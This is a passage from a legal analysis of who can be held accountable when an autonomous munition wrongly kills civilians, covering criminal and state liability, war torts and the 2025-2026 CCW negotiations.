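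The liability of a general who approves the munition for a whole war is less clear, because some wrongful strikes are then practically certain. But prosecutors charge particular attacks, and armies also know that some of their ordinary shells will go astray. Treating such statistical knowledge as intent to attack civilians would be a large step.

The prosecutor might instead charge an indiscriminate attack, which does not require proof that the attacker wanted to hit civilians. The Rome Statute has no such general crime. According to Gaeta, the ICC can apparently prosecute indiscriminate attacks without that proof only if they were disproportionate, and only in wars between states. The accused must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. This charge could fit a commander who sent the munition over a crowded town to destroy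 one abandoned tank, but not one who sent it into an almost empty desert.

### The operator

If the operator activated the munition, she performed an act of attack, and the prosecutor would next examine her mental element. If the commander launched it while the operator supervised, the operator's only contribution was failing to press the stop button.

The law on criminal liability for failing to act is unsettled. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because the delegates who negotiated it could not agree on one. Bo nevertheless expects prosecutions to shift towards omissions, because armies increasingly plan for people to supervise machines.

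A statement of expected use can supply the duty on which a charge of omission depends. If it makes the operator responsible for stopping attacks on buses and lists buses as a known failure, she will find it hard to explain why she did nothing while one filled her screen for thirty seconds. The statement can also help her if it allots twenty seconds to decide and only eight are recorded in the log, because she then lacked the means to carry out her duty.

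The operator who was looking at her phone never became aware of the bus, so she was negligent at most. Her own country may still punish her. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalize certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat such negligence as a disciplinary matter.

National law on road accidents is often stricter. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the Tesla's driver. Gaeta explains that the driver still had to supervise the system, so its part in the crash seems not to have affected his responsibility.

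### The deployer

The deployer is the most likely defendant because she chose the weapon, the place and the limits. According to Bo and colleagues, a prosecutor may be able to prove intent or knowledge by showing that the user departed from the conditions in the legal review or the manual.

The departure from the expected use has to concern the danger that led to the harm. Ignoring the ban on flights over towns is evidence that the commander knew about the risk to people on buses. If she broke a rule about wind speed and the munition then hit a bus for an unrelated reason, the breach is weak evidence of what she foresaw.

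A commander who used the weapon only as approved has a strong defence, because she may assume that the testers and reviewers did their jobs in good faith. But the approval will not protect her if she had other information, such as a report that refugees had just entered the area.

Writing down known failures makes the commander aware of the danger, which brings her closer to recklessness. But recklessness also requires an unjustifiable risk, so if the reviewers measured and accepted an error rate of one truck in two hundred, she can argue that competent people thought the risk reasonable. That argument works for an ordinary mission against tanks but is weaker if she launched only to try out a new battery.

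A rule that depends on knowledge also rewards officers who avoid learning things. A commander who read about the weapon's known failures before using it may be guilty of a crime, while one who left the report unopened may only be negligent. An army can largely prevent this by requiring everyone who deploys the weapon to sign for a list of its known failures before launch.

Failing to verify a target violates the duty to take precautions, but Bo and colleagues point out that it is not a war crime in itself. A prosecutor may use the failure as evidence that the commander intended to attack civilians, though it will usually suggest haste instead.

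Human Rights Watch (2015), in a report subtitled *The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*, argues that direct responsibility would fall short because a person could be directly responsible for a robot's criminal acts only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. That is too narrow if "wilfully" includes recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held, but it is closer to the law applied at the ICC. The report also concerns weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, whose users are unlikely to foresee civilian casualties. The accountability gap should be smaller for a munition whose users know its error rates and keep it to a small area for half an hour.

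### The superior

Suppose the deployer reports to a colonel. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if subordinates under his effective control commit crimes and he fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes, so a form of negligence is enough for the colonel.

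Command responsibility gets around the difficulty of proving intent only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the deployer knowingly sent the munition to attack a bus, she committed a crime, and the colonel may be guilty for not stopping her. If she was only reckless, and the court holds that recklessness is not enough, there is no crime for which he could answer, even if he should have seen the danger.

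Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. Human Rights Watch considers this possibility and finds four obstacles:

- A machine has no mental element, so it cannot commit the underlying crime.
- The commander may not know, or have reason to know, what it is about to do.
- He cannot punish it, and it may act too fast for him to prevent the attack.
- He may lack effective control, for instance because communications have failed.

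The first obstacle alone seems decisive. States in the CCW have also agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that people should not anthropomorphise these weapons. Command responsibility makes more sense when applied to the people who launch and supervise the munition.

A court can convict a human soldier of a crime even if the commander had no warning. If an autonomous weapon carries out the same act, nobody is guilty until earlier incidents have put the commander on notice. Human Rights Watch calls the time before then an "accountability-free period", during which the weapon may kill repeatedly. The organization also asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would give notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model.

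One soldier's crime is little evidence of how the next soldier will behave, but a fault in one munition is probably present in every other munition running the same frozen software. A superior who learns that version 14 attacked a truck at dusk therefore has a reason to ground every copy. The period without accountability could end after one strike if the army investigates promptly and tells its commanders. It will last longer if fifty munitions fail on the same evening, or if nobody examines the wreckage.

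The colonel's paperwork can also count against him. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a superior had information that put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also covers what he would have learned by doing his job properly. If the colonel's unit requests an exception to the same limit every week, he should ask what it is doing with the munition. Bo and colleagues report an argument that a commander could be negligent for not installing an available update that made a weapon more accurate. But updates can change how a weapon behaves, so it would be safer to expect him to find out whether testers had approved the new version.

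Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats that command responsibility is "ill suited" to autonomous weapons, and extends the argument to policing. It adds that operators cannot predict or prevent harmful results from "black box" systems whose workings nobody can explain. This overstates the difficulty, because a commander can know that a weapon attacked half of the buses in its trials without understanding its network's weights. If nobody has tested the weapon, though, she will have little basis for predicting what it will do.

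### The developer

Developers make many of the decisions that determine what a weapon will attack, often years before a war, but a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta concludes that programmers cannot, in principle, be responsible for war crimes when a weapon fails, because they usually work in peacetime and not on a particular war. She notes that Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers retain some control over the weapon after others begin to use it, and could be responsible if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime.

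The time between development and use is shrinking for weapons that run on software. A team that retrains the desert munition every two weeks on images from an ongoing war is working in close connection with that war. Bo and colleagues also think developers could upgrade a weapon during a conflict or have enough control over its capabilities to be linked to a crime.

The most plausible charge against a developer is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. Outside the ICC, a prosecutor must generally prove that the developer made a substantial contribution and knew that it would assist a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the developer must also have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who hides a fault to meet a delivery date has a different purpose. If the commander lacked the mental element because nobody told her about the fault, she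 committed no crime that the engineer could have aided.

A developer who secretly trained the munition to attack buses could be liable under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, which also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. The commander would then be closer to the developer's instrument than to an accomplice. Such cases are probably rare, and proving one would require access to the training data and the engineers' messages.

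Honest documentation protects developers. If they warned the army in their statement that the munition attacks buses, and the army used it over a town anyway, they can show that they neither wanted nor concealed the danger. But if they recorded the problem with buses in internal fault reports and left it out of the statement, the omission is evidence against them, although it may prove fraud or negligence more easily than a war crime.

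American civil law has similar limits. Human Rights Watch explains that a military contractor usually cannot be sued over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not conceal a danger it knew about. A separate rule blocks claims arising from combat, which is why relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 could sue neither the United States nor the maker of the air defence system on the USS Vincennes. A contractor that hides a known failure may lose the first protection but still be covered by the combat rule.

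Human Rights Watch warns that placing too much responsibility on manufacturers may make operators more willing to use autonomous weapons in dangerous situations, if they believe someone else will be held accountable for mistakes.

### The soldier's honest mistake

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor in Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased, and he expects machines will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than human soldiers do.

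Heller applies the same comparison to accountability. According to Bo, he argues that a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be civilian. Nor does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, unless he suspected that it might. Since the law already leaves such deaths unpunished, Heller is concerned about the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects it to be smaller if machines identify targets better.

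This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every civilian death in war should lead to a conviction. It is a less complete answer to Human Rights Watch, whose comparison is with a soldier who commits a crime. The desert munition's attack on the truck resembles an honest mistake more than a massacre, so Heller's comparison fits it better. But some human mistakes are reckless, and a court may convict the soldier who made them. When software makes the same kind of mistake, any human recklessness came earlier and is harder to prove.

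It also matters how one measures the gap. Suppose human crews wrongly attack 50 civilian vehicles, and a prosecutor could prove recklessness in ten of these cases. That leaves 40 attacks for which nobody is guilty. Suppose autonomous weapons would wrongly attack only 20, with one provable case of recklessness, which leaves 19. The number of unpunished attacks has fallen from 40 to 19, but their share of all wrongful attacks has risen from 80% to 95%. Heller's argument supports measuring the gap by the number, which surely matters more to the people in the vehicles. The share still matters for deterrence, because users who see that almost nobody is convicted may launch more often and with less care, and wrongful attacks could then rise from 20 to 50.

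Bo makes two main objections. The first is that the existing gap is avoidable. It persists partly because the law focuses on intended harm, and partly because states lack the will to pursue cases and assume that some mistakes are inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which the person estimating casualties blames the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone feels innocent. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide a fault in how the whole organisation works.

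Bo's second objection is that nobody can neatly separate human errors from machine errors. People label the training data and choose the target profiles, and software then influences what other people decide. She quotes a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets. One source in the report said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before authorising a bombing. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a person approved each attack, but a wrongful strike after such a brief check is partly the software's error and partly a human one. Bo also doubts that anyone has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to compare them with machine errors.

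Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that psychologists have studied how people decide under pressure, and that armies have extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. He accepts that machines may have biased data and that no test covers every battlefield, but says the same is true of people. An army cannot realistically expose recruits to the fear of death, but it can test a machine in far more situations, and those tests don't need to reproduce fear.

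Heller also says that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers in the particular situation. He thinks this may soon be possible in the air and at sea, but may take decades, or never happen, in close urban fighting. This burden of proof makes his position less permissive than it first appears, and meeting it requires the kind of evidence that a statement of expected use should contain.

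Bo's point about linked errors is the stronger of her two objections for a criminal court, because a better overall accuracy rate does not help a judge decide whether a particular planner, commander or engineer knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. But her point does not refute Heller's moral argument. If the combined system of people and machines kills fewer civilians than people using older weapons, that is a strong reason to use it, and the greater difficulty of prosecution is a drawback to weigh against that reason.

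### Possible remedies

The simplest reform would be to make recklessness sufficient for liability. Bo expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk. States need not wait for the ICC. Bo and colleagues note that national law can already accept *dolus eventualis* as a sufficient mental element. A recklessness standard would cover the commander who knew about the buses and sent the munition over the town without a good reason, but not the commander in the herder's case, who neither knew nor should have known of the error.

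Courts would still have to decide which risks are unjustifiable. If they judged this entirely in hindsight, commanders might avoid an autonomous weapon even where it was safer for civilians than artillery. A written approval that lists measured error rates would give judges a starting point, but they should not treat it as conclusive, or armies will approve higher rates.

A new offence could cover conduct that existing war crimes miss, such as knowingly using an autonomous weapon outside its approved limits and thereby endangering civilians. This would be easier to prove than intent to attack civilians, because the prosecutor could compare the orders with the approval. The offence would need an exception for emergencies, such as tanks shelling a hospital. It would also give armies a reason to write approvals too vague to breach, so it would work only alongside rules on what an approval must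 contain.

Gaeta raises the possibility of holding the people who approve a weapon criminally responsible, though she says the idea needs further study. If the duty to review weapons under Article 36 also bound individuals, those who seriously violated it might be criminally liable for failing to determine that a weapon was unlawful. Such an offence would cover reviewers who approved the munition without reading the trial results, even if they did so long before the war. It would have to require a serious failure, because reviewers who feared prison for every honest error would probably approve nothing or resign.

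Specific duties in military regulations would deal with most carelessness better than criminal law. Bo and colleagues urge states to spell out the knowledge and care they expect from each person involved, and to work out which accidents testing and training should have made foreseeable. A tester could have a duty to report every unexplained attack, a deployer to check the known failures, and a superior to suspend use of a software version after a wrongful strike. Anyone who broke one of these duties could be demoted, dismissed or court-martialled, even without proof that they meant to harm civilians. Carrying out these duties would also warn others about the weapon's failures, making it easier to convict someone who ignored a warning if another death followed.

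Strict liability, which requires no fault, would cover even the herder's death. Human Rights Watch objects that it would only produce compensation, without moral judgement, retribution or deterrence. The objection goes too far on deterrence, since large payments can make an army or a company more careful. But strict liability is a bad basis for imprisoning someone who had neither knowledge nor intent. The herder's family would have a better claim against the state that launched the munition than against anyone who worked on it.

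## What states owe, and what they have agreed

The herder's family could base a claim on the law of state responsibility, which does not depend on finding a guilty person. Under articles the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, what a country's soldiers do counts as the country's own act, even when the soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the commander sends the desert munition over a town despite the written prohibition, the attack still counts as her state's act. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

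A state can breach many of its duties without intending to. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault, so what a claimant must prove depends on the obligation. Genocide, for example, requires specific intent, whereas the duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

A claimant against a state can also combine the failures of several people. A criminal court might acquit the tester, the reviewing officer and the commander who each made a mistake before the herder's death, because each knew only some of the facts. But the state acted through all three, so the family would not have to show which of them was most to blame.

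The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied these rules to the Ugandan army's conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2005 it held Uganda responsible for killings and looting by its soldiers, whether or not they had exceeded their orders. In 2022 it set the compensation at $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people.

### Where state responsibility stops

A state owes reparation for deaths it causes only if it has breached an obligation. Many lawyers, though not all, think an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule against attacking civilians. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people directing it mistook an aid worker's car for a threat. The US Air Force's inspector general found errors in how they had carried out the strike but no violation of the law of war, and called it an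 honest mistake.

People chose that target, but a state could make the same argument about a target selected by a munition. If the army could easily have run trials at dusk but didn't, its mistake looks less reasonable. If nobody had reason to run them, the family may have no claim against the state either, so the hardest case for criminal law is also hard for state responsibility.

Even a family with a good claim may have no court to hear it. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italian courts should not have heard claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes, because a state is immune in another country's courts for what its armed forces do in an armed conflict.

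Victims and their families may not win claims in the attacking state's own courts. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, which killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. Germany's highest civil court rejected the relatives' claims in 2016, ruling that the German law on officials' liability did not cover military operations abroad. But in 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not shown sufficient grounds for considering the compound a military target. A state with no record of why its army launched a munition would struggle to defend itself in such a court.

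Governments often pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, about $250,000 per victim, and Iran dropped its case at the ICJ. After the Kunduz strike, Germany gave each family about $5,000. Such payments can reach families sooner than a court award would, but they provide very little accountability because the government does not have to explain what went wrong.

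### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the person responsible has to pay the victim. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a category of "war torts", serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state would have to pay. She thought an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village even though nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave nobody to convict. She compared this to the Industrial Revolution, when modern tort law developed in response to injuries from new machines.

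Crootof favours strict liability, and in 2022 she extended her proposal to all weapons and to lawful acts that harm civilians. The extended version would clearly cover the herder, whereas the original would cover him only if his death counted as a serious violation, which the state would dispute.

A 1972 treaty already applies strict liability to another dangerous technology, space objects. A state that launches one must pay for damage it does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

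Strict liability could also make armies test more, but the size of the payment matters as much as the legal rule. Suppose a state expects its munitions to strike ten trucks by mistake, killing one person each time, and that spending $1 million on extra trials at dusk would halve the number of strikes. If the state must pay $250,000 for each death, the trials save it $1.25 million, more than they cost. At $5,000 for each death, they save only $25,000. If the state pays only when somebody proves a breach, and hardly anyone can, they save it almost nothing.

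One objection to war torts is that taxpayers would pay, while the people who made the decisions would lose nothing. A rich state might treat the payments as the price of using the weapon. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside war crimes, so a commander who acted recklessly could still face trial. But when nobody is guilty of a crime, the payments deter only if the defence ministry bears the cost, for instance out of its own budget.

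A rule limited to autonomous weapons might also encourage armies to use weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose autonomous munitions would kill 20 civilians in a campaign and artillery would kill 50. At $250,000 for each death, the state would owe $5 million in compensation if it used the munitions and nothing if it used artillery. Crootof later proposed extending the rule to all weapons, which removes this problem because the state would then owe $12.5 million if it used artillery.

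Families would still have to prove who killed their relatives, which is difficult when several armies fly similar drones over the same area. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that use force most often have the least reason to. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS has five paragraphs on responsibility and accountability, none of which mentions compensation.

### Suing the manufacturer

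American rules protect military contractors, and one of them shielded the maker of the Vincennes's air defence system. In most legal systems the family would also have to prove a defect. Because the munition is designed to destroy vehicles, they would need to show that it was not supposed to attack this one. The statement of expected use and the test results might establish that, but the army and the company hold them and will probably claim secrecy. The company can also argue that the commander, not its engineers, chose the time and place.

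Software trained on data complicates the usual distinction between a design defect and a manufacturing defect. A cracked fuse is a manufacturing defect, because the munition differs from the design that the government approved. If contractors labelled 500 training photographs of trucks as tanks, every munition contains the same error, and lawyers could argue about whether the government approved it. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply a new directive on defective products that defines software as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to a weapon fired in a foreign war.

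It may be more practical for the state to pay the family and then recover the money from the company. In the purchase contract, the two parties could make the statement of expected use a warranty, with a maximum error rate for each condition they have tested. An army that used the munition outside those conditions would lose the warranty, so it would have a financial reason to notice when actual use drifted from expected use. The company would charge more for the risk or offer a narrower warranty. The army would at least learn from a narrow warranty what the company was not confident about.

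### The 2019 principles and the 2025 draft

In 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers in its history of the talks. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another calls for accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control, and a third for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding, and none requires an army to use a weapon the way it was tested.

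The December 2025 draft was more detailed, but firmer about responsibility than about testing. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions, again because machines cannot take over that role. States *must* ensure individual accountability and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. The draft used only *should* for ensuring that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use", through testing with realistic simulations of operational environments and training for operators and their superiors.

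A state could accept every duty to investigate and punish, yet skip the tests that would show what its commanders had reason to expect of an autonomous weapon. Investigators would then have little to compare a strike with.

The draft's rules on use went further, prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These are context controls, though the draft did not call them that. However, under the diplomats' rules, no passage had consensus until the whole text did.

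### What happened to the text in September 2026

By July 2026 the draft also required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

The final week of talks began on 31 August, and by 2 September the chair's latest version of the testing passage had dropped "realistic" and "variable". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate, Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" restored. Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned in a joint statement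 that, without "variable", states could test a weapon in a narrow range of environments that did not reflect how they would use it.

The delegates also argued over "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable". Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking how predictable a weapon had to be. The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It added that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decisions, not to tracing an outcome back to an accountable person. The Utrecht statement replied that predictability is implicitly necessary, because a commander cannot take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing the effects of an attack. Its proposal that states keep operational logs good enough for them to review how a weapon had functioned would have helped investigators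 more than any other suggestion that day.

The chair's next draft instead required less of states. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he said he had cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. He had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, the text now required only that a weapon "can be understood". This small change matters for accountability because a list of known failures can be understood even if a commander never reads it and launches the munition without knowing that it attacks buses.

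States adopted the report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after more cuts to the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays a Washington Post article in which anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats led a rewrite in the last 15 hours. According to the sources, the two countries each had about ten legal experts, while smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The rewrite reportedly removed the phrase "predictable and reliable", the provisions on ethics, and a requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

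The last of these cuts was smaller than it may sound. The December draft had called for a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's targeting functions. A commander could do this before launch, and the draft did not require anyone to approve each target. A rule requiring such approval would have turned every autonomous weapon into one where a human makes the final choice.

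A week later, diplomats took stock at a meeting that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. The chair listed what the report contained, France listed what was absent, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. Together with the press account, their statements give this picture:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
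|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | People and states remain responsible and accountable | Kept, but without practical details |
| Human control | Required, with suggested limits on targets, time, area and engagements | Kept, with less guidance on how to apply it |
| Understanding | People should understand the weapon in its expected use | Weakened: its use and anticipated effects can be understood |
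| Testing | Includes realistic simulations | Weakened: no technical details of tests |
| Modified weapons | New review if targeting or effects change significantly | Dropped |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Dropped |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Dropped |
| Unlawful weapons | States refrain from making or transferring them | Dropped |
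| Predictability and reliability | Not named as requirements until a later draft | Dropped |

Two of the dropped provisions covered ways a weapon's behaviour can depart from what reviewers approved, one through developers' updates and the other through changes the weapon makes during a mission. Without them, a state can follow the whole text and still field a munition whose software differs from the version its lawyers reviewed.

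The definition became stricter. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that it depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them. A state therefore cannot exempt a weapon from the text by promising to use it only with a human choosing targets. Sari points out in his EJIL: Talk! article that the word "capable" may cover a great deal, since even a sensor that could feed data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and need a legal review.

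Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, complained that states' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considers the agreed text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

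### The November compromise

On 21 November 2026, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference responded to the report by giving the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the experts have finished drafting. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". Treaty supporters had wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few states were able to block it.

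**The United States** prefers voluntary norms. In September it wanted the group to spend more time on how existing law applies to these weapons, and on when and how states should review modified systems, treating the missing rule on modifications as work still to be done. It also proposed that states share their practices voluntarily. The Washington Post noted that the clauses reportedly deleted in September resembled provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. If so, the United States may object less to the content of such rules than to other countries holding it to them.

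Russia sees no convincing case for extra restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons may help armies comply with it, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.

**Turkey** joined the consensus with conditions. It does not want the group's work to be a step towards a treaty or the basis for one. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties a state already has, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that nothing in the text requires anyone to share source code or training data, which a foreign investigator would want to see.

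**Support for a treaty** has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the figure at more than 70 a year later. By the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98, though Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the conference. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing. Switzerland also wants binding rules but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments.

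**The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)** wants a treaty that adds to existing law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The desert munition would meet both rules on paper, but not if its crew had added trucks to the target list.

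Stop Killer Robots also wants binding rules. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the March session, it welcomed the passage stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. In November it criticised the new mandate for delaying a ban on weapons that target people.

The duty to spare civilians applies to a new weapon without a new treaty, as those who think existing law suffices argue. But existing law does not specify how many trials an army must run, what records it must keep, or when retrained software counts as a new weapon. The disagreement over Article 36 also shows that the duty to review weapons does not bind every state in the same way. A treaty could fill these gaps, but only for the countries that join it. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines or the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, both of which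 were negotiated outside the CCW after talks inside it failed to produce a ban.

A voluntary text that set out proper tests and logs, and that the largest military powers followed, might do more for the herder's family than a binding one that only repeated existing duties. But the current text was already voluntary, and the September cuts removed its details.

### Does any agreed text require a match?

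No text that states have agreed in the CCW requires an autonomous weapon's actual use to match its expected use. The nearest passage in the adopted report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It concerns what people can know beforehand, and does not oblige a commander to stay within the conditions that testers examined. The December 2025 draft, which states never adopted, came closer by combining understanding of the "expected use" with limits on each mission and on changes that the weapon makes itself.

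The closest binding rules predate the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and Article 57 requires precautions before and during an attack. A commander who sends the munition into a town where nobody has tested it may well break these rules. The reason would be that she could not foresee or limit the harm, not that she departed from the approval. If she had good evidence that the munition was safe there, she could ignore the approval without violating the Protocol, although her army might still court-martial her.
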